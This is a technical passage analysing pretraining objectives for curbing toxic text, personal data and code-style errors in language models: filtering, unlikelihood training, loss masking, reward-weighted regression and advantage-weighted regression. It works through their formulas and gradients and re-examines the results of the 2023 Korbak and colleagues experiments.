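Filtering is now common among developers of leading models. Rathi and Radford cite reports of it from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and O'Brien and colleagues add Anthropic. But in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the reports they examined gave precise details of what the developers had removed, how they had found it, how much there was, or how they had checked the result.

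Reflection filtered sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text of a model with 501 billion parameters, and left filters for individual harms to future work (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. It had also gone through safety post-training, so these figures cannot show how much the filtering contributed.

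To measure that contribution, a developer would need to train a second model in the same way on unfiltered text. This would be extremely expensive with a 501-billion-parameter model. It is feasible at smaller sizes, and Minder and colleagues needed about 6,300 GPU-hours for each 3-billion-parameter model. But a comparison between small models can miss an effect. In their experiment, training on the comments from the start reduced risky choices by about 2 percentage points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 100 billion tokens, and by about 18 points in the larger one.

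## Unlikelihood training: penalising unwanted tokens

Unlikelihood training keeps the unwanted text that filtering would remove, and lowers the probability of each unwanted token. In the 2023 experiment, this made it very hard to elicit toxic text from the toxicity model but damaged the model's prediction of ordinary text. It barely reduced personal data or style errors. The formula and the settings that Korbak and colleagues chose explain part of these results. Later results from Wang and colleagues suggest that loss masking, which leaves unwanted tokens out of the loss instead of penalising them, brings most of the benefit with less damage.

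### Origin in repetitive text

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) proposed the unlikelihood objective in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. A model that always picks the most likely next word tends to fall into loops such as "Portuguese, Portuguese, Portuguese". The team trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always picking the most likely word. In its continuations, 44.2% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

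At every position in the training text, their remedy adds a penalty on all the words that have already appeared in the passage, except the one that comes next. In "The dog chased a cat up the tree", the model still learns by maximum likelihood to predict "tree", and at the same position it learns to give lower probabilities to earlier words such as "dog", "chased" and "cat".

In a second version, the model wrote its own continuations, and training penalised the words in any sequence it repeated. This stage took only 1,500 updates after ordinary training.

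| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Different words used | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 44.2% | 10,800 | 25.64 |
| Penalty on training text | 28.3% | 13,200 | 26.91 |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 13.7% | 13,100 | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 15,400 | 26.72 |

The penalty on training text raised perplexity by only about 5% and greatly reduced repetition. Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the maximum-likelihood model in 41 of 50 comparisons.

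### The objective with a cut-off

Korbak and colleagues adapted the penalty to scored segments. Their objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}}(x) = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) \ge t} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) < t} \; \sum_{j=1}^{|x^i|} \log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\right)$$

where $x^i_j$ is the $j$-th token of segment $i$, $t$ is the cut-off, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Segments at or above the cut-off contribute their ordinary log-likelihood. In a flagged segment, one below the cut-off, each token contributes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all other tokens together.

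The paper's formula also penalises segments whose reward equals the cut-off. Since no reward exceeds zero, a cut-off of zero would penalise every segment, which the researchers almost certainly did not intend. The version above therefore treats segments at the cut-off as acceptable, as the paper does for conditional training.

| Task | Cut-off $t$ | Penalty strength $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | −0.00078 | 1 |
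| Personal data | 0 | 1 |
| Code style | 0 | 0.01 |

In the original method, Welleck and colleagues always trained the model to predict the true next token and never penalised that token. The 2023 version penalises the true next token in flagged segments and has no likelihood term for those segments. Training therefore makes "idiot" less likely at some position without specifying which word should replace it.

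### What one update does

A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The gradient gives the direction and size of the push that training applies to each logit. For a penalised token with probability $p$ and logit $a$, and any other token $k$ with probability $p_k$ and logit $a_k$, the gradient of the penalty term is

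$$\frac{\partial \log(1-p)}{\partial a} = -\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = -p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log(1-p)}{\partial a_k} = \frac{p\,p_k}{1-p}$$

The table compares this with maximum likelihood and loss masking.

| Objective | Push on the token in the text | Push on any other token $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | up by $1-p$ | down by $p_k$ |
| Unlikelihood | down by $\alpha p$ | up by $\alpha p\,p_k/(1-p)$ |
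| Loss masking | none | none |

Each penalty therefore weakens as the token's probability falls. At $\alpha = 1$, a token with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.9, while one with probability 0.001 gets a push of only 0.001. Penalising a rare insult thus barely corrects it, but also barely disturbs the model.

When unlikelihood training lowers a token's probability, the freed probability goes mainly to tokens that were already likely. Suppose the model gives an insult a probability of 0.5, a second word 0.4 and a third word 0.1. After one update with a step size of 1, applied directly to the logits, the insult falls to 0.30, the second word rises to 0.59 and the third rises only to 0.11. The second word gets about 95% of the freed probability, so if it is also an insult, the update has mostly moved probability from one insult to another.

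### One insult and ten digits

This redistribution may explain why the same objective worked against toxicity but not against personal data. Suppose the model gives one insult a probability of 0.9 after some phrase. A penalty lowers the insult's logit by 0.9 and raises the logits of all the other words by a total of 0.9.

Now suppose the phrase is the start of a phone number, and ten equally common digits share the probability of 0.9, so each has 0.09. When a flagged sentence contains a 7, the penalty lowers the logit of 7 by 0.09 and raises each of the other nine digits' logits by about 0.009, or 0.08 in total. If the next flagged sentence contains a 3, its penalty raises the logit of 7 slightly. Averaged over many sentences, each penalty lowers the ten digits' logits by only about 0.01 in total. Names are similar, because hundreds of them can fill the same place in a sentence.

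This explanation comes from the formula, and the 2023 study did not test it. It also accounts for only part of the result. Flagged sentences have no likelihood term, so the model is not directly trained to write the names and numbers in them, and this alone should reduce the personal data in its output.

Suppose, for example, that half of the continuations of a phrase are one harmless word and the other half are unwanted text, and that the scorer flags 90% of the unwanted continuations. The first two rows of the table give the total probability of unwanted text under the model that best fits each objective. The third row is for a different case, in which a harmless word always follows some phrase and half of its occurrences are in flagged sentences. It gives the probability of that word.

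| Case | Maximum likelihood | Loss masking | Unlikelihood, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unwanted text is always the same insult | 50% | 9% | 5% |
| The unwanted text is one of ten equally common digits | 50% | 9% | 8.5% |
| A harmless word that always follows | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The penalty nearly halves what remains of the insult after masking, but it barely reduces the digits any further. In both rows, most of the reduction comes from not training on the flagged text. Korbak and colleagues found only a slight reduction in personal data, so the model must have learned much of it from text that wasn't flagged, perhaps from sentences in which Scrubadub missed a name. A run with $\alpha = 0$, which amounts to loss masking, would have shown whether the penalty helped at all.

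### Settings that weakened the penalty

For personal data, a single detected item put a sentence below the cut-off, and the penalty then applied to every token in the sentence. In "Please contact Maria Lopez at the front desk", the model might give "Maria" a probability of 0.001 after "contact" and "desk" a probability of 0.8 after "front". The penalty on "desk" is then 800 times as strong as the penalty on "Maria". Names and numbers are usually hard to predict, so most of the penalty in a flagged sentence falls on harmless words.

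Toxic sentences also contain harmless words, so the toxicity task had the same problem. But insults tend to reuse a small set of words, which gives the penalty a more consistent target.

For code, $\alpha$ was only 0.01. Suppose that a share $g$ of a token's occurrences after some phrase are in acceptable lines, and that no other token ever follows the phrase. If the model cannot tell in advance which lines are flagged, its best probability for the token is

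$$p = \frac{g}{g + \alpha(1-g)}$$

When 95% of the occurrences are in flagged lines, $g$ is 0.05, and the best probability is 5% with $\alpha = 1$ but still 84% with $\alpha = 0.01$. The researchers chose $\alpha$ based on the misalignment score and the KL divergence from Codex, so stronger penalties presumably gave a worse combination of the two.

The penalty is so small that the objective is almost the same as masking every flagged line. This may explain why the unlikelihood model had the lowest HumanEval scores. It was barely trained to predict flagged lines and, unlike the filtered model, did not get extra passes over the clean lines to compensate.

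The penalty can also apply to the wrong tokens. For example, when a blank line is missing before a function, the penalty makes `def` and the function's name less likely, although both are correct.

### Why the toxicity model lost so much ability

The most likely reason for the very low LAMBADA accuracy is that the penalty covered far too much ordinary text. The cut-off was only slightly laxer than the one Korbak and colleagues used for conditional training, which labelled about 5% of sentences "good". They did not publish the share of sentences that passed the laxer cut-off, but many of those that failed must have been harmless, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic was enough.

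A mistaken "bad" label does little damage in conditional training, because the model still learns from the sentence. In unlikelihood training, the same mistake makes every word of the sentence less likely. If a quarter of sentences passed and the model could not predict which ones, the formula above gives an optimal probability of 25% for a word that always follows its phrase, whereas maximum likelihood would give it 100%. The unlikelihood objective also does not specify which words should receive the other 75%, so a wrong word could become the most probable.

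This kind of damage would directly lower scores on LAMBADA, which tests last-word prediction. It would affect GLUE scores less, because fine-tuning replaces the model's word predictions with a classifier that relies on the model's internal features. This is consistent with the results, in which the toxicity model still kept most of pretraining's benefit on GLUE.

Welleck and colleagues penalised randomly chosen words in a model's own continuations, which provides some evidence on overly broad penalties. Penalising 10% of the words cut repeated four-word sequences from 42.9% to 25.3% and left perplexity about the same. Penalising 90% left repetition almost unchanged at 43.4%, cut the number of different words in the continuations from 10,600 to 5,300, and raised perplexity from 24.6 to 26.5. Half of the updates in both runs used ordinary maximum likelihood, which probably limited the damage.

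This account makes it harder to explain the personal-data model, which matched maximum likelihood on LAMBADA despite having the same penalty strength. Its cut-off may have flagged fewer sentences, but the researchers did not publish that share either. Flagged sentences may also have been easier to recognise. A name signals that the rest of the sentence is penalised, so the model can keep its normal predictions for sentences without names. Tiny differences in toxicity score between harmless sentences provide no such signal.

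These explanations suggest two checks before a training run. A developer can measure what share of all tokens the cut-off would penalise, and read a sample of the flagged sentences to see how many are harmless. The 2023 toxicity settings would probably have failed both checks.

### Penalties in fine-tuning

Researchers have studied penalties more closely in fine-tuning than in pretraining, mostly in work on direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair of answers, DPO lowers the log probability of the worse one. Minimising $\log p$ for a single token pushes its logit down with strength $1-p$, which approaches 1 as the token becomes less likely, whereas the push from the unlikelihood penalty fades to zero. DPO therefore limits the push in another way, by giving each pair a weight that shrinks once the model clearly favours the better answer.

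Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), found that a version of the method without this weight can make a language model degenerate. They also tested a method they call unlikelihood, using penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1. It raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. When the task was to write positive film reviews, DPO achieved higher rewards than unlikelihood and every other method they tried at the same distance from the original model.

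Later work describes problems that arise when the gradient lowering a token's probability stays large. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a "squeezing effect", in which lowering one token's probability raises that of the token that was already most likely and reduces that of nearly all the others. The effect is worse when the penalised token was already unlikely. In vision-language models, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces unstable training to bad answers to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO's weight often fails to shrink the gradient from these answers enough.

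These results apply only partly to the 2023 objective, because its penalty on an improbable token is tiny. It is more likely to cause trouble by penalising tokens that are probable and harmless. But it also tends to favour tokens that are already likely, and it lacks a safeguard that DPO has. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) points out that training on the better answer in DPO counteracts the squeezing caused by the worse one. The 2023 objective does not pair flagged sentences with better versions.

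The same paper found that DPO can lower the probability of both answers even when a better answer is present. It proves that this is more likely when the model has similar internal representations of the two answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observed a related effect between examples. Updating on one pair of answers had a negligible effect on unrelated text, but when the researchers trained on many pairs at once, each pair also affected similar answers in other pairs. In pretraining, a penalty on insults could affect angry but harmless writing in the same way.

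### Loss masking as a gentler alternative

Wang and colleagues directly compared the unlikelihood penalty with loss masking in their continued pretraining of OLMo 1B on about 4 billion tokens. Both are variants of an approach they call SLUNG ("Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate"), and both keep toxic tokens in the context.

The researchers added Reddit posts containing 212 million tokens. A classifier scored each sentence from 0 to 1. The researchers treated sentences scoring below 0.0001 as not toxic, those above 0.99 as definitely toxic, and the rest as possibly toxic. The last column of the table gives each model's perplexity on harmless Reddit posts held out from training.

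| Training | Not toxic (97 million tokens) | Possibly toxic (81 million) | Definitely toxic (34 million) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Harmless sentences only | Predicted | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Maximum likelihood | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | 17.41 |
| Loss masking | Predicted | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | Predicted | Predicted | Penalised | 17.91 |

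Unlikelihood training had a perplexity about 4% higher than loss masking, but these two runs also treated the possibly toxic sentences differently. The comparison with maximum likelihood is cleaner because the unlikelihood and maximum-likelihood runs differ only in how they treated the 34 million definitely toxic tokens. Penalising these tokens instead of predicting them raised perplexity from 17.41 to 17.91. The researchers suggest that the penalty moved the model away from Reddit-like text in general. The penalised model still predicted such text better than the original model, which had not trained on these posts.

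The team left the possibly toxic sentences out of the penalty because including them slightly degraded the model. Many of those sentences were harmless. A false alarm is worse under unlikelihood training than under loss masking, because penalising a harmless word teaches the model something false, while masking it only wastes one training example. The 2023 toxicity cut-off would fall inside this "possibly toxic" range if the two classifiers' scores were comparable. The comparison is only rough, but it supports the view that the 2023 penalty was too broad.

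The researchers measured generated toxicity by having each model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the results with Perspective API. They measured recognition by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. Both variants wrote much less toxic text than the maximum-likelihood model and recognised toxic comments better. Both were on the frontier between low toxicity and good recognition, so neither beat the other on both measures. The same was true after instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example requests and answers.

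The toxicity test could miss some insults because the models always chose the most likely next token. Loss masking does not train the model to make insults less likely, so it might lose more of its advantage under random sampling than unlikelihood training would.

The two methods differed more as the amount of toxic text grew. In shorter runs of 1 billion tokens, the team added between 20 million and 320 million tokens of toxic Reddit posts. Both methods stayed on the frontier with small amounts, but loss masking gave the better combination with larger amounts, as recognition kept improving and generated toxicity rose only a little. The team ran each setting once, so small differences are weak evidence.

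A second experiment tested whether a model can learn facts about people without learning to write their names. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers about fictitious authors, masking or penalising only the tokens in their names. They then asked the model questions about the authors and had GPT-4o grade the answers.

| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
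|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Maximum likelihood | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Loss masking | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model often produced names because it copied them from the questions. Both selective methods nearly eliminated this copying, and the models wrote "she" or "he" instead. Unlikelihood training suppressed names somewhat more than the other method. The two methods were about equally accurate, but both gave fewer correct answers than maximum likelihood.

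Unlikelihood training suppressed names well in this test, although it had done little to reduce personal data in 2023. An important difference is that the labels here marked exactly the tokens of each name, with no classifier errors, and all other words were trained on as usual. The names also belonged to a fixed set of authors that appeared three times in training, and the test counted only those names. A pretraining corpus contains a vast number of names, and the aim there is to avoid generating personal details in general, including those of people who don't appear in the training data.

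## Reward-weighted regression: weighting each sentence by its score

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains the model to predict every sentence, including toxic ones, but gives less weight to sentences with low rewards. Unlike unlikelihood training, it has no penalty term. A constant called β controls how much the reward affects the weight. In the 2023 experiment, β was so large for at least two of the three tasks that RWR was almost the same objective as maximum likelihood. This explains why the output was hardly any cleaner, but not why the models lost ability.

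### From robot control to text

Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal introduced the method for robots in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007). Operational space control means choosing commands for a robot's joints so that, for example, its hand follows a given path. The robot tries some commands, and a reward measures how well each one worked. A regression then fits a controller to these commands, giving the successful ones more weight, and the robot tries again with the new controller.

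Korbak and colleagues applied the same weighting to a fixed collection of text. Their objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RWR}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x^i)}{\beta}\right) \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

where $R(x^i)$ is the reward of segment $i$. A segment with a reward of zero has a weight of 1, and all others weigh less because no reward is above zero. With a large β, all the weights are close to 1. With a small β, they drop steeply as the reward falls.

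In robot control the effect compounds, because each new controller produces the attempts for the next round. If a poor action gets 0.9 times the weight of a good one, its odds fall to about 0.35 of their original value after ten rounds. Pretraining applies the weights to text that people wrote, so the effect does not compound, even if the model trains on the text several times.

Some post-training methods return to repeated rounds of weighting. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, Li He, He Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a language model with weights based on rewards that another AI model assigns during training, and present this as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Success in post-training would not show that a single round of weighting works on a pretraining corpus.

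### What the model learns

The effect of the weights on a model that fits its training text perfectly follows from a short calculation. Take one context, and let $q(s)$ be the share of its occurrences in the training text that continue with segment $s$. Each segment has the weight $w(s) = \exp(R(s)/\beta)$. RWR then looks for the probabilities $\pi(s)$ that maximise

$$\sum_s q(s)\, w(s) \log \pi(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s \pi(s) = 1$$

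At the maximum, $q(s)\,w(s)/\pi(s)$ must have the same value for every segment, since otherwise moving a little probability from one segment to another would increase the total. Therefore

$$\pi(s) = \frac{q(s)\exp(R(s)/\beta)}{\sum_{s'} q(s')\exp(R(s')/\beta)}$$

The model learns the distribution of the training text, multiplied by the weights and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

The same distribution maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the training text, so a larger β penalises departures from that text more heavily. At β = 10, a departure of 0.1 units of KL must raise the average reward by at least 1, the whole range of the toxicity reward, to offset the penalty.

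The next table shows how often the model would produce an insult after a given phrase if the insult has a reward of −1 and all other continuations are clean.

| Share of insults in the training text | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 48% | 27% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 87% | 65% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Weighting works well only in contexts where insults are rare. If every continuation of a context in the training text is an equally bad insult, the weights cancel out and have no effect. Hostile prompts may create such contexts, so a model trained with RWR could write clean text unprompted but still answer abusive prompts with insults.

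RWR lowers the probability of harmless words in a bad sentence less than unlikelihood training does. Suppose half the sentences beginning "My neighbour" continue "is an idiot" and the other half "is a teacher". At β = 1, RWR lowers the probability of "is an idiot" from 50% to 27%. The probability of "is" stays at 100% because both versions contain it. Unlikelihood training can halve the probability of a word like this.

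### The weights in the 2023 experiment

Korbak and colleagues used a β of 10 for personal data and code. For toxicity, their paper reports a β of 1, but *keen_clarke*, which they list as their toxicity model for RWR, has a β of 10 in the settings on its page on Hugging Face, a model-hosting website. A toxicity model fine-tuned with AWR, also on Hugging Face, matches the paper's learning rate and batch size, but its β is also 10 where the paper has 1. The paper may contain a misprint, or the released models may come from different runs.

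The results fit β = 10 better than β = 1. At β = 1, plainly toxic sentences would lose almost two thirds of their influence, which could reduce the misalignment score from 0.0141 to as little as 0.005, but Korbak and colleagues report only a slight improvement. At β = 10, the score could fall by at most about 10%, to 0.0128. If a few very toxic texts account for most of the score, a drop that small is within the chance variation of a sample of 4,096 texts.

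The table applies the formula to the earlier examples of the three rewards. The last column gives the β at which each segment would keep a tenth of its weight.

| Segment | Reward | Weight in the experiment | β for a weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plainly toxic sentence | −0.997 | 0.37 (β = 1) or 0.91 (β = 10) | 0.43 |
| A 100-character sentence with one e-mail address | −0.01 | 0.999 | 0.0043 |
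| "The capital of France is Paris." | −0.065 | 0.994 | 0.028 |
| An 82-character line of code that is too long | −0.012 | 0.999 | 0.005 |
| `x,y=5,6` | −0.43 | 0.96 | 0.19 |

For personal data, the weights were nearly equal. Even a sentence with one detected item for every ten characters would keep 99% of its weight. If no sentence has a higher rate than that, a model that fits the weighted text perfectly can produce at most about 1% less personal data than one trained by maximum likelihood.

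These calculations assume that the researchers' code applies the published formula without rescaling or clipping the rewards.

### Choosing β

To reduce a segment's weight to $1/k$ of that of a clean one, a developer can set

$$\beta = \frac{-R}{\ln k}$$

where $R$ is the reward of a typical unwanted segment. For a tenfold cut, $\ln k$ is about 2.3, which gives the last column of the table. To match the thirteenfold reduction in toxicity that conditional training achieved, β would have to be about 0.39, provided the model learned the weighted distribution exactly.

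No single β works well for the personal-data reward, because the reward depends heavily on sentence length. At β = 0.0043, the 100-character sentence with an e-mail address has a weight of 0.1. A 500-character sentence with one phone number has a weight of 0.63, while the sentence about Paris has a weight of less than one millionth. The model would learn almost nothing from short sentences that name places but would still learn phone numbers from long ones.

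A developer could avoid this by giving every flagged sentence a reward of −1 and every other sentence a reward of zero. With β = 0.43, each flagged sentence would have a weight of 0.1, whatever its length. But this discards the graded score, which is the main reason to choose RWR over a method with a cut-off.

The toxicity reward suits the exponential better, as the weights for five toxicity scores show:

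| Toxicity score | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.43 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.0008 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.997 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 0.43, RWR cuts the weight of a plainly toxic sentence tenfold and gives almost the same weight to two harmless sentences with scores of 0.0005 and 0.0008. Small scorer biases would therefore barely change the weights under RWR, although they could affect which harmless documents the 2023 filter kept.

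Korbak and colleagues do not say which values of β they tried. They used a β of 0.1 for AWR on personal data, so their search probably went at least that low. With RWR, even a β of 0.1 would leave a sentence containing one e-mail address with 90% of its weight. If they tried nothing lower for RWR, they missed the range where it could have had much effect on personal data.

### When β is very small

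As β approaches zero, so does the weight of any segment with a negative reward. In the personal-data and code tasks, a clean segment has a reward of exactly zero and keeps its full weight. RWR then becomes equivalent to masking the loss on every segment with a negative reward.

Even in this limit, RWR cannot push an insult's probability below what the model would learn from other training text. If the scorer misses half of the insults that follow some phrase, the model still learns from the missed half to continue that phrase with insults. A smaller β does not help, because the missed sentences have the same weight as clean ones.

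The toxicity task has a different limit, because Detoxify gives even harmless sentences a score slightly above zero. At β = 0.05, RWR is close to loss masking, because it removes nearly all the weight from plainly toxic sentences and very little from harmless ones. At β = 0.0002, harmless sentences also lose most of their weight, and one that scores 0.0008 gets less than a quarter of the weight of one that scores 0.0005. With a still smaller β, the best-fitting model would give nearly all the probability in each context to the continuation with the lowest toxicity score, so meaningless score differences between harmless sentences would determine what it writes.

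The useful values for toxicity are therefore probably between about 0.05 and 0.5. At the lower end, a developer might as well use loss masking, because it needs only a cut-off and Wang and colleagues have tested it on a larger model.

### Why ability fell when the weights barely changed

RWR reduced ability on most measures in the 2023 experiment, but the weights probably didn't cause this. If 1% of sentences are plainly toxic, a β of 1 lowers the total weight of the training text by only 0.6%, and a β of 10 lowers it by 0.1%. The models were also trained with Adam, an algorithm that largely cancels the scale of the gradient, so slightly smaller weights would barely slow training.

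The much larger batch size for RWR and AWR is a possible cause in the toxicity task. *keen_clarke* was trained on 3.3 billion tokens in 3,147 updates of about a million tokens each. The RWR model for the personal-data task, described on the Hugging Face page for *gifted_hugle*, was trained on the same number of tokens with a batch size of 64, in 50,354 updates.

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but under Adam it does not make each step much longer. RWR used a learning rate of 0.0005 in both tasks. The toxicity model therefore took a sixteenth as many steps of about the same length, and it may have been undertrained.

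AWR's results in the toxicity task fit this explanation. The AWR model took as few steps as the RWR model, but with twice the learning rate. It scored 6 points lower on GLUE than the maximum-likelihood model, while the RWR model scored 14 points lower. However, AWR also subtracts a learned prediction from the reward, so its smaller drop might have nothing to do with the learning rate.

The batch size may not be to blame, because Korbak and colleagues tried the same set of batch sizes and learning rates for every objective and kept the combination with the best training loss. If that search was reliable, RWR had a worse training loss with a batch size of 64, so the smaller batch might not have produced a better model. But at β = 10, RWR is so close to maximum likelihood that the same settings should suit both. The search chose a batch size of 1,024 for RWR and 64 for maximum likelihood, which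 suggests that it was noisy or that the two programs differed in some other way.

Batch size cannot explain the personal-data results, because the RWR and maximum-likelihood models had the same batch size and learning rate. According to the formula, their objectives were also almost the same, so the models should have been about as similar as two runs of one experiment. Yet the RWR model scored lower on LAMBADA and GLUE and resisted adversarial prompts significantly better.

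Some of these differences may be due to chance. On STS-B, the sentence-similarity task in GLUE, the RWR model averaged 72.5 over three fine-tuning runs, with a standard deviation of 5.4, while the maximum-likelihood model averaged 77.2. Two RWR runs near 76 and one near 65 would give about that average and standard deviation, so a single bad run could account for most of the gap. If the other differences are also due to chance, similar gaps between other objectives in the 2023 experiment could be too.

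Another possible cause is how Korbak and colleagues implemented RWR. Their code runs it as AWR with the constant α set to 1. In the published AWR formula, this setting stops the model from learning to predict the reward, but the weight still depends on the prediction. Unless the code leaves the prediction out, an untrained part of the network would change every weight by an arbitrary amount. At β = 10, a prediction of 0.5 would change a weight by about 5%, far more than an e-mail address does.

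For code, the RWR model was trained with the same batch size as the maximum-likelihood model but a slightly higher learning rate, 0.001 instead of 0.0008. Both the paper and Hugging Face list a β of 10 for an RWR code model. At that setting, even `x,y=5,6` keeps 96% of its weight, so the weighting probably contributes little to the lower HumanEval scores.

Training the toxicity model by maximum likelihood with a batch size of 1,024 would test the batch-size explanation directly. If that model also lost about 14 points on GLUE, the objective would not be the cause. Training with RWR at β = 0.43 and a batch size of 64 would show how well the method works when its weights differ noticeably. Korbak and colleagues reported neither run. By a common rule of thumb, each would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or a few hours on one modern GPU.

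## Advantage-weighted regression: adding a learned baseline

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) differs from RWR only in that it subtracts a baseline from the reward before computing the weight. The baseline is the model's own learned prediction of the reward for the sentence it is processing. A sentence therefore loses weight only if it scores worse than predicted. The baseline helped considerably in the simulated robot tasks for which researchers designed AWR. It probably helps much less in pretraining, and one detail of the implementation can cancel most of the weighting.

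### Advantages in robot control

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) developed advantage-weighted regression (AWR) for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. The return of an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting less. The value of a state, such as the position of a robot's limbs, is the average return from that state. The advantage of an action is its return minus the value of the state in which it was taken.

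Suppose two actions in an easy state have returns of 10 and 9, and two actions in a hard state have returns of 2 and 1. At β = 1, RWR gives the worse action in the easy state about 1,100 times the weight of the better action in the hard state, so the program learns almost nothing about the hard state. AWR first subtracts each state's value, 9.5 for the easy state and 1.5 for the hard one, so the better action in each state has a weight of 1.65 and the worse one 0.61.

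The ideal result of training is the same with or without the baseline. Peng and colleagues derive the same kind of solution as for RWR, in which the frequencies in the data are multiplied by the weights and rescaled. Subtracting a state's value multiplies every weight in that state by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. The baseline only changes how much each state counts in training, which matters when a network cannot fit every state perfectly.

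AWR did far better than RWR on most of the team's simulated tasks. The table gives average returns over five runs, and each task has its own scale.

| Task | RWR | AWR |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 406 | 5,813 |
| Running on four legs | 181 | 5,067 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 185 | 229 |

The baseline accounts for only part of these gaps. AWR also reused data from earlier rounds, while the RWR program discarded its data after each round. When the team removed only the baseline from AWR, performance still fell noticeably.

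### The objective for text

Korbak and colleagues trained the language model and the reward prediction together, by maximising

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AWR}}(x) ={}& \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{|x^i|} \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x^i) - V_\theta(x^i_j)}{\beta}\right) \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j}) \\ &- (1-\alpha) \sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{|x^i|} \left[V_\theta(x^i_j) - R(x^i)\right]^2\end{aligned}$$

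The first line is a weighted log-likelihood, as in RWR. The second penalises the squared error of the value estimate $V_\theta$, and α sets the relative weight of the two. A single linear layer, the value head, computes the estimate at each token from the network's internal features. The language model and the value head share all the other layers.

In language-model pretraining, the learned baseline predicts only the reward of the current sentence or line, whereas in robot control it also covers later rewards. An insult that starts a long quarrel therefore counts no more than one that ends it.

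A program also has to treat the weight as a fixed number when it adjusts the value estimate. Otherwise, training could improve the first line by predicting rewards that are too high, which shrinks every weight and so reduces the penalty for predicting text badly. The published formula does not state this condition.

### A sentence that turns hostile

Suppose the sentence "You are an idiot and nobody likes you" has a reward of −0.9 and β is 1. Suppose also that the value estimate is −0.05 until the network has processed "idiot" and −0.85 from then on.

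| Part of the sentence | Value estimate | Advantage | AWR weight | RWR weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | −0.05 | −0.85 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| "and nobody likes you" | −0.85 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

AWR treats the insult much as RWR does, but it trains on the hostile text that follows at almost full weight, because the learned baseline already accounts for the low reward there. With the baseline, the model therefore again learns to imitate text that has already turned bad.

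This would make no difference to a model that fitted the weighted text perfectly. If every continuation of "You are an idiot" is equally hostile, RWR's weights cancel out as well, and both objectives lead to the same probabilities. But a real model has limited capacity, and under AWR it uses more of that capacity to learn how hostile sentences continue, which could make it more fluent in answering abuse with abuse. This is an inference from the formula, and the 2023 experiment did not test it.

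The baseline also works in the opposite direction. Suppose a polite reply with a reward near zero follows a string of insults, and the estimate at the start of the reply is −0.5. The first words then get a weight of 1.65, whereas RWR weights never exceed 1. AWR therefore emphasises the point where a conversation becomes civil again, but only for a few words, until the estimate recovers.

### Before or after the token

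The example assumes that the program computes each value estimate before the network processes the token to be weighted. The notation $V_\theta(x^i_j)$ doesn't show whether Korbak and colleagues did this or computed the estimate just after the network processed the token.

The choice can determine whether AWR has any effect. Suppose "My neighbour is" is followed half the time by "stupid", with a reward of −0.9, and half the time by "friendly", with a reward of 0. β is again 1, and the value estimates are accurate.

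| Method | Weight of "stupid" | Weight of "friendly" | Learned probability of "stupid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWR | 0.41 | 1 | 29% |
| AWR, estimate before the token | 0.64 | 1.57 | 29% |
| AWR, estimate after the token | 1 | 1 | 50% |

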